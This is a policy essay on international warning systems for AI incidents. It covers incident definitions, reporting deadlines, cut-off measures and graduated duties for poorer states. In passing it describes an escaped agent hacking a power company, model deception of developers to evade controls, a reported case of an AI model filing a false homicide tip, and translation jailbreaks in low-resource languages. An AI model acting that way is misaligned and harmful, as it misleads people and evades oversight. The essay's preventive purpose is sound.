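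Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. As of mid-November, EconoTimes found no public statement of what counts as a serious incident, who staffs the notification channel or what either side must do after an alert. Neither government had published a response time. Christopher LaRoche warned in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article, summarised by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

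Suppose an AI agent that a Chinese company is testing escapes and breaks into an American power company. A message saying that this was an accident, and that the developer has stopped the agent, could prevent retaliation, but only if someone in Washington is on duty to read it and has a way to check it. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with part of this problem in 1987, when they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchanged messages in agreed formats. But a line doesn't help if one side won't answer, as happened in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon.

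It is unclear whether the November dialogue settled any of this. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails", but adds that the leaders did not discuss a definition of superintelligence.

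The military commitment is valuable, but it does not cover a civilian agent that escapes from a test. Since the meeting, neither government appears to have announced what would trigger use of the channel, who would staff it or how quickly they would respond. Neither appears to have confirmed that officials held the separate dialogue. The two governments had discussed AI at least once before the meeting, during trade consultations in September (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The leaders' next chance to settle the details is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

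Political support for the channel is uncertain. About a week after the September summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that a Chinese spokesman, asked whether the deal could serve as a framework for global governance, said the UN should be the main channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, which seems realistic between rivals. Even a channel that worked perfectly would leave out Barbados, because the public statements don't commit either government to passing warnings on.

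### Which events should trigger a warning

The EU and two American states have already had to define an AI incident for their own reporting rules.

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
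| EU code of practice, most capable models | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches such as the theft of a model's weights | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
| California | Deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York, from January 2027 | Events similar to California's | 72 hours |

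These rules mostly cover harm that has already happened. The EU's wording on critical infrastructure is especially poorly suited to prevention, because a disruption counts only if it is irreversible. California's clause on deception is better because it requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must have happened outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

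None of the four rules requires anyone to tell a government outside the EU or the United States. The EU's general cybersecurity law comes closer to what states need. If a significant incident affects several member states, the country that learns of it must inform the others.

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, have a more useful definition of a reportable event. A state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of an outbreak that meets at least two of four criteria: its impact on public health is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it has a significant risk of spreading internationally, and there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. Officials can apply these criteria before they know what the disease is and before anyone has died. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notification.

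States could adapt the test to AI with these questions:

- Could the event kill people or stop an essential service?
- Did the system act in a way its developer did not expect, or get round a safeguard?
- Could the same model, software or attack reach another state?
- Could part of the harm become irreversible before anyone responds?

Answering yes to at least two of the questions would require a report. The report would be urgent if one of those questions was about deaths and essential services or about irreversibility. Otherwise it could go into a slower system for near misses. An agent that gets out of a test and into one company's network, as in the Hugging Face case, would require an urgent report if it could have altered software used in hospitals. A chatbot that gives one person a wrong answer would not require a report.

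Near misses are worth reporting because they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, developed in 1990, shows how to grade them. It runs from 0 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. A rating can reflect harm to people and the environment, damage to barriers inside the plant, or the failure of safety systems. A 1989 fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain released no radioactive material, but it rates a 3 because it disabled several safety systems and left so little to prevent an accident.

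An AI scale could likewise give a high rating to an agent that got past every safeguard but happened to do nothing harmful. States should not wait for a rating before sending a warning, because an accurate one can take too long. Japan first gave the Fukushima accident of March 2011 a provisional rating of 4, then raised it to 5 six days later and to 7 after a month.

### How fast a warning has to arrive

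Suppose an AI-run attack has reached 10 organisations when someone notices it, and the number doubles every six hours. It would reach 160 organisations after 24 hours and 40,960 after 72. A developer that took the full 72 hours New York law allows would comply with the law, but its warning would come too late for almost all of those organisations.

If harm doubles every *d* hours, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* hours.

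| Doubling time | Growth in 24 hours | Growth in 72 hours | Growth in 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 16-fold | 4,096-fold | The attack runs out of targets first |
| 1 day | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32,768-fold |
| 1 week | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold | 4.4-fold |

Real attacks slow down as they run out of vulnerable computers, so the largest figures are upper limits. Even so, a 72-hour deadline suits only slow incidents, and a 15-day deadline suits only very slow ones or those already over.

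The same formula gives the time limit for the whole procedure. If harm doubles every *d* hours and responders can cope with *K* times the harm that existed when someone noticed it, they have *d* × log₂ *K* hours to contain it. For example, if harm doubles every six hours, ten organisations were affected when someone noticed, and there are enough technicians to help 160, then *K* is 16 and responders have 24 hours. If officials spend ten hours classifying the event and six confirming it, eight hours remain for everything else.

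The health regulations give a state 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to notify the WHO, or 72 in all. That is fast enough for many diseases. The outbreak in the earlier example, which doubled every five days, would grow only about 1.5-fold in that time. States should not simply apply the same deadline to software incidents.

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to notify others "forthwith", with no numerical deadline, if an accident may release radioactive material across a border in amounts that could matter for another state's safety. "Forthwith" can apply to accidents that unfold at any speed, but it makes it hard to show that a state has broken the rule.

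A better rule would require a little information quickly and more later. The EU's cybersecurity law already does this, with an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 and a final report within about a month. For a fast AI incident, states could require a bare alert within an hour of classifying it as urgent. If the harm doubles every six hours, an hour's delay adds about 12%. The alert would only need to identify the system, describe the signs to look for and give a phone number that someone will answer. An hour is demanding, but large developers already have staff on call for outages.

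American and European reporting deadlines generally run from when a developer discovers or becomes aware of an incident. A developer that seldom checks its records can therefore report an incident months after it happens without missing the deadline. To prevent this, states would have to separately require developers to check for incidents regularly.

### Who hears it, and what stays confidential

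OpenAI told Australia about its agent's intrusion by writing to a department's general email address. The International Health Regulations require every state to name an office that the WHO can reach at any hour. Members of the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, keep similar contact points for urgent help with investigations. An AI arrangement could use the same people. A developer may not know which countries its agent has reached, so it should be able to send one alert to its own government or a central body, which would pass it on.

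Warning every government is risky, because some may want to exploit the weakness themselves. States could send everyone an alert that identifies the product to check and the signs of an intrusion, without explaining how to carry one out. They could reserve technical details for organisations that run the product. Incident response teams already mark messages with a colour to show how far recipients may share them. The International Health Regulations also sometimes let the WHO withhold a notification from other states, for example until it has confirmed that a disease is spreading internationally.

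The more costly the action a sender requests, the surer it should be that the threat is real. Suppose a true warning would prevent $100 million of damage. If the sender asks recipients only to check their records, at a total cost of $1 million, the warning is worth sending when the chance of a real threat exceeds 1%. If the sender asks them to disconnect their systems, at a cost of $50 million, the chance has to exceed 50%. The sender can therefore warn first, mark the message as unconfirmed, and ask for drastic action once it knows more. People would learn to ignore the messages after too many false alarms, which is a reason to keep the urgent category small.

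Confirming an AI incident mostly means finding out whose system is involved, whether anyone intended the harm and whether the system is still running. Under the International Health Regulations, the WHO can ask a state about a rumour and expect at least an initial reply within 24 hours. For AI, the developer's home state would need the power to get the answers from the developer.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

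A minor case from July 2026 shows where a real warning was held up. Anthropic had told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police. According to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026), on 18 July the model filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved killing, although it had none.

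Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October (CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026)), 81 days after its model sent it. The police called the delay unacceptable and said such cases involve "real victims, grieving families" (Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)).

Detection was the weak step. The tip had been marked as spam, so the police had little reason to investigate it, and only Anthropic's records could show that an AI model had written it. A program that flagged every form an agent sent to a real website could have alerted staff the same day. Anthropic would then have had to tell the police by 21 July under a 72-hour deadline, or by 2 August under a 15-day one. Such deadlines start at discovery, so neither would have required Anthropic to find the tip sooner.

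How to classify this incident is less obvious. Nobody died and the police could discard the tip, so the incident would probably fall outside every definition in the table of EU and American rules. It meets two criteria of the adapted health test, because the model's behaviour was unexpected and an agent that visits random webpages could just as easily pick a police site in another country. That would make it a near miss for the slower system, which seems right for a false tip that nobody believed. If the model had named a suspect and detectives had acted on the tip, the harm to that person might have been hard to undo.

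Notification and confirmation should have been easy, because the police needed to know only which tip to ignore and whether the model had sent others. If the site had been in Barbados, Anthropic would have had to find the right office in a foreign government, and no rule would have required it to try.

To contain the problem, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It also published a report on 9 October, which Anderson says disclosed a separate case of a model submitting forms to another government website instead of stopping before submission. The report gave other developers a chance to check their own tests for the same mistake, which they could have done in July.

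### Stopping the system

After a warning, states need someone who can act on it. The options differ in who controls them and in what they leave running.

| Measure | Who can take it | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Patching a flaw | The software's maintainer, then every user | Attacks on computers without the patch, or through other flaws |
| Suspending an account | The developer | The same person with another account or another model |
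| Suspending a service | The developer, or its home state by order | Models from other suppliers |
| Cutting off a model in one country | The buyer state, if it has the right | Agents that attack from servers abroad |
| Seizing servers | The state where they are located | Copies on other servers |

Patching protects people no matter which model an attacker uses, and it is the only measure in the table that makes the target harder to attack. But it cannot help against a model that gives harmful medical advice, and it takes longest in organisations with the fewest technicians.

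A developer can suspend a careless or criminal customer's account in minutes without affecting anyone else. But if the model itself is faulty, the developer has to suspend the whole service, which cuts off hospitals as well as the attacker. Users who depend on a model should therefore get a little notice where the danger allows, and should practise working without it.

Mia Mottley's proposed "kill switch" would let the country that bought the model decide whether to shut it off there. Its main advantage is that Barbados would not have to persuade a foreign company or government before protecting its own hospitals. The technology is not a great obstacle, because developers already refuse service to some countries. They could agree in the contract to stop answering requests from Barbados as soon as an authorised official there sends a signed order.

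Such a switch would miss some users, however. People can disguise their location, and many use a model unknowingly because a supplier has built it into another product. Barbados would need a list of the services that depend on each model, to make the cut-off complete and to know what would stop working. A government could also abuse the power. Several have shut down the internet during elections or protests, and a general right to cut off AI would give them another tool. The right should therefore cover only incidents that meet an agreed test, and a government using it should have to give reasons. Any cut-off should lapse after a few days unless a court or independent body extends it.

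A small country may also struggle to obtain the right. A developer could decide that the Barbadian market is too small to justify building the switch. It would find it harder to refuse if the Caribbean states bought jointly.

None of these measures can recall an open-weight model. Patching protects the target but does not change the model, and someone running a private copy has no account to suspend or service to cut off.

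Police can seize computers that run those copies, as they do with computers used in other crimes. In February 2024, agencies from ten countries disrupted LockBit, a group that extorted money by encrypting victims' data, and took down 34 of its servers. The group had a new site running within a week. The operation still damaged its business, but seizing servers hinders an attacker more reliably than it removes a program.

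For open-weight models, the most useful warning may come before publication. The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents covers likely releases of radioactive material as well as actual ones. Similarly, a developer that plans to publish a model with dangerous hacking abilities could be required to tell other states some weeks ahead, so that they can patch the systems most at risk. The notice could be longer if testers first find the ability in a closed model, since open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about half a year.

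### Why states keep quiet

All of this depends on states reporting bad news about themselves. Their record in health and nuclear safety is mixed.

The health regulations worked fairly well in 2009. The United States reported its first two cases of a new influenza virus on 18 April, Mexico shared information about its own outbreaks, and the WHO declared an international emergency a week later. At the end of 2019, the WHO's office in China learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a statement on the city health commission's website. The WHO asked China for more information on 1 January 2020, and China replied on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline. The regulations contain no penalty for missing it.

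States wrote the nuclear convention because the Soviet government was slow to disclose the Chernobyl accident. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the government said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish plant had set off radiation alarms. States adopted the convention five months later. It gave them a common procedure and a centre at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Japan informed about Fukushima on the day of the accident. But in autumn 2017, monitors across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear plant. Russia denied that an accident had happened there, and no state has ever acknowledged one. The amounts were harmless, but if they had been dangerous, other states would still have had no way to compel an answer.

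The event scale gives journalists and the public a simple way to compare accidents. It is voluntary and states rate their own events, so it cannot reveal an accident that a government hides.

Governments often have understandable reasons not to report an incident. In November 2021, South African scientists quickly identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and their government reported it to the WHO. Within days, dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa, and South Africa complained that they were punishing it for being good at detection. A state that reports an AI incident could likewise drive customers away from its AI companies, face claims for damages, reveal that its security agencies missed an intrusion, or show a rival which of its systems are still vulnerable. A government has the strongest reason to stay silent when it suspects its own spies caused the incident.

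States could make reporting less risky by agreeing that a prompt report is not an admission of liability, and that any restrictions on the reporting country need published evidence and an end date. Aviation has gone further for near misses. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and other aviation staff, and removed the names before sharing the lessons. People who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. AI companies could get the same terms for near misses, unless they hide an incident and report it only when someone else is about to.

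No incentive will persuade every government to report an incident, so a warning system also needs other sources. The WHO can act on unofficial reports and ask the state concerned to verify them, as it did with Wuhan. Radiation drifts across borders, where anyone with a monitor can measure it. AI agents leave less obvious traces, mostly in the records of the companies they break into and the cloud providers whose computers they use. Those companies should be able to report to an international body without first getting permission from a government that would prefer to keep quiet.

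## Fitting duties to what each state can carry out

A warning helps only if someone in the receiving state can answer it, find the affected computers and disconnect them. Many states have too few people to do this. Giving every state the same duties on the same day would put these states in breach at once, while exempting them would leave places where harm could spread unchecked. Graduated duties are the usual compromise, and several existing treaties show which versions work.

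### What states lack

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 500 computer security incident response teams in high-income countries. Only six of about 25 low-income countries have a team in the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, the leading international association of such teams. Gill shortens this to 500 teams against six, but the first figure counts teams and the second counts countries, and some low-income countries may have a team outside the forum. Even with these caveats, the gap is wide. Even Costa Rica, a much richer country, had to declare a national emergency after a ransomware attack in 2022.

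Computing power is concentrated in the United States and China, and other resources are just as unevenly distributed. The figures below on models and data centres come from a Costa Rican co-chair's speech in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, a session of the Global Dialogue in July 2026. The figures on national strategies come from *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, a 2025 United Nations report by Guterres, and those on use come from Boechat's *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (2026).

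| Resource | Where there is more | Where there is less |
|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2025 | United States 59, China 35 | All other countries together 13 |
| Investment in data centres, 2024 | Other continents 97% | Africa 3% |
| States with a national AI strategy, 2024 | 41% of all UN members | 16% of the least developed countries |
| Working-age people using generative AI, April to June 2026 | 28.8% in the Global North | 16.2% in the Global South |

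Nobody appears to publish a count of the people who test AI models for governments, but membership of the international network of AI safety institutes gives a rough idea of where they work. Of its ten founding members in 2024, Kenya was the only one outside the high-income group.

Testers also need access to the models. According to The Next Web (2026), the UN scientific panel warns that poorer nations may be unable to inspect or audit the systems they increasingly depend on. An ordinary customer account is enough to check how a model answers medical questions, but not to examine it with its safeguards off. Open weights allow the second kind of test, but the World Bank finds that the share of notable new models with open weights has fallen steadily since 2020.

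Language makes the shortage worse, because safeguards tested in English may not work in a state's own languages. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated 520 harmful requests into languages with little online text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. For 79% of the requests, at least one translation got past GPT-4's safeguards, compared with under 1% in English. Developers have improved their models since, but the panel's November 2026 brief found that users can still get past safeguards more easily in some such languages, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*.

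The protection could be failing in the model, in the filters around it, or in both, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers. Testers therefore have to examine the model and the finished product separately, which doubles the work for the states with the fewest testers. Using the models in other languages can also cost up to five times as much as in English, according to the UN Development Programme's *Building Safer AI for All Languages*.

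### Why one weak state concerns the others

Suppose a program that copies itself has reached 20 states, and it can spread back from any state that fails to contain it. If each state has a 95% chance of containing it, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If each state has a 99% chance, that rises to about 82%. Each state would need about a 99.5% chance for all 20 to have a 90% chance of succeeding.

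A high average does not help much if one state is far behind. If 19 states each have a 99% chance of success and the last has only 50%, all 20 succeed in 41% of cases. Making the 19 strong states perfect would raise this to just 50%, while bringing the weak one up to 95% would raise it to 78%. A rich state may therefore protect itself better by paying for a response team abroad than by improving its own.

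The calculation applies only to harm that spreads from place to place. A chatbot's wrong medical answer in one country does not put patients elsewhere at risk unless they use the same model. The states may also fail at the same time, for example because they all bought the same security software. The chance that all 20 succeed would then be higher than 36%, but any failure would affect all of them at once, and none could help the others.

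Health ministries faced the same problem with smallpox. Rich countries had largely eliminated the disease by the 1950s but had to keep vaccinating people against imported cases. They could stop safely only after the eradication campaign had reached the poorest countries. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

### What international law already requires

The duty of due diligence long predates AI. In 1941, an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged crops and timber in the United States. In 1949, after British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states. A state meets its duty of due diligence if it takes every measure reasonably open to it, even if harm follows.

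The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out steps for states in its 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities. The state where the activity takes place must require prior authorisation, have the risks assessed, notify and consult the states likely to be harmed, and warn them without delay in an emergency. These are most of the steps a preventive framework for AI needs.

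The articles have two weaknesses for this purpose. They are not a treaty, although some of the steps are also part of customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. They also cover only activities that could cause significant harm through their "physical consequences", a phrase the commission chose partly to exclude harm from economic policy. The articles might cover an escaped agent that cut the power to a foreign hospital. It is doubtful that they would cover one that destroyed bank records, and they almost certainly would not cover one that damaged trust in an election.

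In its commentary, the commission expects more care from a state with a developed economy and administration than from a poor one, but some vigilance from every state. The ICJ similarly held, in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, that what due diligence requires depends partly on a state's capabilities, so a rich state must do more than a very poor one to meet the duty. But the court also held that limited means do not justify undue delay or a general exemption.

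The opinion does not bind states as a judgment would, and it concerns the environment. A government could accept everything the court said about states' means and still deny that the duty extends to software. The reasoning is still a good basis for a graduated AI agreement, because it allows duties to start later in poor states without excusing any state from them entirely.

### Developers' hosts and everyone else

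A state that hosts a frontier developer can inspect the company, see its test results and order it to stop, but a state that only uses foreign models can do none of these things, however rich it is. The two therefore need different duties, and a state whose data centres run models for customers abroad needs its own set.

| Role | What only this state can do | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts a frontier developer | Order the developer to test, change or withdraw a model | License frontier models, have them tested, answer other states' questions, halt dangerous systems |
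| Hosts the servers | Disconnect the computers or seize them | Know who rents large amounts of computing power, act on urgent requests |
| Only uses models | Protect its own hospitals, banks and networks | Answer warnings, keep essential services able to run without the model, report incidents |

One state can have all three roles, as the United States does. A state that lacks money may reasonably delay the duties in the last row, but not those in the first. The law of the sea offers a precedent. Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 10,000 people, sponsored a company that wanted to explore the international seabed for minerals, but worried that it could not afford the liability. At Nauru's suggestion, the International Seabed Authority asked an international tribunal what duties a sponsoring state has. In 2011, the tribunal's seabed chamber answered that rich and poor sponsors have the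 same basic duties, because companies would otherwise set up in the states with the weakest rules. It allowed some variation according to states' capabilities, for example in how they apply precaution.

The same rule would work for AI. A poor state could still host a frontier developer, but it would need inspectors first, and it could charge the developer for them.

### How four treaties adjust their duties

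Costa Rica's co-chair suggested at the July session that countries agree on minimum compatible rules and then phase them in according to their institutions' capacity (United Nations). Countries have tried versions of this in four agreements.

| Agreement | Who decides what can wait | Who pays for help | If a state misses its date |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization (WTO) Trade Facilitation Agreement | The state itself | Donors, by arrangement with each state | It gives notice and gets more time |
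| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | The treaty, which sets one delay for all developing countries | Developed countries, through a common fund | A committee examines the case and can recommend help or sanctions |
| International Health Regulations | The treaty, with extensions on request | Nobody is obliged to | No penalty |
| Pandemic Agreement | Many duties depend on each state's means | Voluntary contributors | No penalty |

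The Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017, aims to speed up customs procedures. Each developing country sorts the required reforms into those it can carry out now, those it needs more time for, and those it needs both time and help for. It then sets dates and, for the last group, says what help it needs. A country that expects to miss a date must say so beforehand. It automatically gets up to 18 more months, or up to three years if it is among the least developed countries. If it still cannot comply after that, experts may examine why.

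By early 2024, members had reported that roughly three-quarters of their commitments were in effect. That figure is self-reported, but WTO economists have also found that the commitments led to about $230 billion in extra trade. The sorting shows early what a state cannot yet do, while others can still help. This approach works partly because faster customs benefit the country that pays for them. Containing an AI attack also protects a state's neighbours, so the state may be slower to spend its own money on it.

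Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, developing countries that used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls got ten more years to phase them out. A fund created in 1990 has approved more than $4 billion to cover their agreed extra costs. If the money fails to arrive, a country can notify the other parties, who cannot start proceedings against it until they have considered the matter. Every UN member has joined, and the world has phased out about 99% of these chemicals, the strongest record of the four treaties. But the protocol dealt with a limited list of chemicals from relatively few factories, and substitutes soon became available, whereas frontier models have no equivalent substitute.

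Without a fund, many states were slow to meet the requirements of the health regulations. They had until June 2012 to develop core capacities, such as laboratories and staff to detect and report outbreaks. Many asked for two more years, and then for another two. By late 2014, only 64 of the 196 states said they had met the standard, and 48 had not replied. Under the regulations, states were to help one another "to the extent possible", but none had to pay a particular sum.

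The Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 has weak financing terms, even though Covid-19 had shown the harm these gaps can do. States are to maintain or increase their own spending and raise money for developing countries, as far as their means allow. A coordinating mechanism will identify needs and match them with funds, but the agreement sets no amount for any state to pay. In 2022, the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that preparing for pandemics would take another $10.5 billion a year in international support. A separate Pandemic Fund raised about $2 billion in its first two years.

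The trade agreement's method of sorting duties would suit states that use AI models but don't develop them, since they know their own weaknesses best. The Montreal fund is the better example to follow for payment. Neither treaty was designed for harm that doubles in hours, so a few duties would have to apply to every state from the start.

### A schedule for a small island state

Corvana, an invented Caribbean state, has 300,000 people, two hospitals, one power company and three government computer-security specialists. It has no AI developer, but its hospitals and banks depend on foreign models.

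| Start | Duty | How Corvana carries it out | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Answer urgent warnings at any hour | An on-call phone, with a regional desk as backup | Corvana |
| Year 1 | Know which essential services use which models | A list from hospitals, banks and the power company | Corvana |
| Year 2 | Keep copies of vital records disconnected from the network | Monthly copies, and a practice restoration once a year | Corvana and the operators |
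| Year 3 | Test models before public services adopt them | A regional testing centre | Member states and donors |
| Year 4, or 18 months after funding arrives if that is later | Contain serious incidents | A response team of six | Donors for five years, then Corvana |
| Before any frontier developer starts work there | All the duties of a host state | Inspectors, paid from licence fees | The developer |

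Even the contact point is hard to staff. A year has 8,760 hours and one person works about 1,700 of them, so staffing a desk around the clock takes at least five people. Corvana has three. Ten islands with separate desks would need more than 50 people, while a shared desk would need only five or six. Corvana would still need its own official with the authority to disconnect a hospital's system, because a foreign duty officer could not give that order.

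The regional centre would leave tests for dangerous hacking or weapons abilities to the large institutes abroad and check what those institutes are unlikely to, such as whether a model recognises a stroke when a patient describes it in the local creole. If a model gave dangerous advice in 5% of cases in English and 10% in creole, the centre would need about 435 cases in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A few doctors who are native speakers could write those cases in several weeks.

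If six testers cost $600,000 a year, twelve states splitting the cost equally would pay $50,000 each. The centre could publish its results but keep some of the test questions private.

The region already has parts of such an arrangement. The Caribbean Public Health Agency, which took over the work of five earlier institutes in 2013, provides laboratory services that many of its members could not afford alone. The Caribbean Telecommunications Union called for a regional AI framework in July 2026, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Caribbean charts united course for artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* reports that Trinidad and Tobago is one of 14 countries that have nominated institutions for a UN-linked network on AI capacity.

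The response team depends on outside money, so the agreement has to say what happens if the money is late. If it arrives in the middle of year 5, Corvana's duty begins at the end of year 6. Until then, a neighbour's team could cover the island under a standing agreement. Corvana should have to submit a costed request by year 2, since it could otherwise postpone the duty by never asking. If no donor has answered within a year, all the parties should have to consider the request together, because donors would find it harder to ignore if everyone could see who had refused.

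### The proposed fund and shared computing

Guterres's 2025 report proposed a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. Governments, foundations and companies would contribute voluntarily, and the fund would close once it had met its goals. The report sorts states into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity to those that develop leading models. Within two to four years, the fund would move a group of countries out of the lowest tier (United Nations).

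In February 2026, Guterres set the fund's target at $3 billion, which he described as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (Daily Tribune (2026)). In July, the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, was still asking governments to establish the fund (*SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026)). As of early December, nobody appears to have publicly pledged any money to it.

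The UN counts 92 states as vulnerable because they are among the least developed, are landlocked or are small islands. Split equally over four years, $3 billion would give each of them about $8 million a year, and $1 billion would give each about $2.7 million. At Corvana's price of $600,000 a year per team, a six-person response team in every one of these states would cost about $55 million a year in total. That excludes equipment and training, and wages vary, but even the smaller fund could cover it.

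The fund may not spend its money that way, though, because it is mainly a development fund. Its definition of the minimum a country needs covers skills, computing power, data, models, a national strategy, international cooperation and basic policies for safe experimentation. It does not include response teams, so a country could meet the definition and still have nobody to answer a warning at night. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), civil society coalitions ask for capacity-building to strengthen regulators and oversight bodies as well, and for research funding to produce local evidence. Reserving a fixed share of the fund for testing and incident response would be a simple way to do this.

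Voluntary donations are also a poor way to fund duties that start only when funding arrives. One suggestion in Guterres's report is that large technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion in transactions, and a company could stop giving at any time. Another suggestion is to copy the bonds that finance vaccines for poor countries. Donor governments made legally binding pledges over 10 to 20 years, and investors bought bonds backed by those pledges, so the money was available early. The bonds nearly doubled the vaccine alliance Gavi's funding in its first five years. Similar bonds would let Corvana hire people for more than a year or two.

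Larger sums have been announced. The AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* includes plans for a $60 billion fund and regional data centres. But Guterres's report notes that several such announcements did not clearly identify where the money would come from. Even if the African fund covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing from the initiatives announced so far.

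Xinhua gives no funding figures for the regional chip pools suggested at Bridgetown. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (January 2026) proposes linking such pools with regional training hubs, multilingual datasets and a voluntary trust fund. UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD, 2025) suggested a global hub modelled on the UN's climate technology centre.

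States can save a lot of money by sharing chips. If ten states each need 64 chips for one month a year, buying separately would take 640 chips, which would sit idle for the other eleven months. If the states take turns, 64 are enough. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the cost falls from $19.2 million to $1.9 million. The saving disappears if all ten need the chips in the same week, as they might during a regional cyberattack. The states should therefore agree beforehand who goes first, and keep an option to rent computing power elsewhere in case a hurricane or the host government closes the shared site.

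For safety, though, chips are probably not the main shortage. Answering a phone takes no chips, and testing a hosted model in creole takes few. According to the UN panel's brief, countries can adapt open models cheaply with rented computing power and carefully chosen local data, and the data is the most reusable investment but currently gets the least money (Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026)). A set of medical test questions in creole could be used for years, while chips soon go out of date.

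### How graduated duties fail

States can comply on paper. Boechat reports that even among the rich countries of the OECD, 83% have a body responsible for AI in public services, but only 39% require a risk assessment before such a system is used. Official scores can also mislead. In 2019, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and the United Kingdom as the two countries best prepared for an epidemic, but both later had high death rates from Covid-19.

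Outside measurements can expose false claims. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of CFC-11 were rising, although the Montreal Protocol had banned the chemical worldwide since 2010. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, where production had officially ended. Emissions fell after the discovery. Air measurements can't show whether a state is able to carry out its AI duties, so drills have to test this instead. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends test messages to see whether national contact points respond in time. An AI secretariat could call Corvana's contact number at 3 a.m. a few times a year, and ask a hospital there to show that it can restore its records.

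A temporary delay can become a permanent exemption. When this happens, the same states usually keep asking for more time for the same reason, as they did under the health regulations. Broad categories of countries cause the same problem. The Montreal Protocol still classes China, South Korea and Singapore as developing countries. If an AI agreement used that list, China could claim extra time even though its companies develop some of the most capable models. Delays should apply to particular duties, require a reason and an end date, and never cover a state's duties as a host.

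If poor states had lighter duties as hosts, unsafe developers might move there. Gill warned the July session that developers may move activities to places with weaker oversight (United Nations). Something similar has happened in shipping, where Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40% of the world's tonnage, although most of the owners are elsewhere. Other countries responded by inspecting foreign ships in their own ports. An early sign that AI developers were moving would be a large contract for computing power in a state with no inspectors. Inspection is too late once a developer has trained a model there and published its weights, so the host's duties have to begin before training starts.

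Aid can also make a state more dependent. If one developer donates the models, chips and testing software, the recipient may hesitate to publish a bad result about that developer and may have to stop testing when the donation ends. The World Bank advises countries to avoid deepening their dependence on any single supplier. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, object to a more basic assumption, that more access to AI is always good, and ask which companies and investors benefit when a risky technology spreads.

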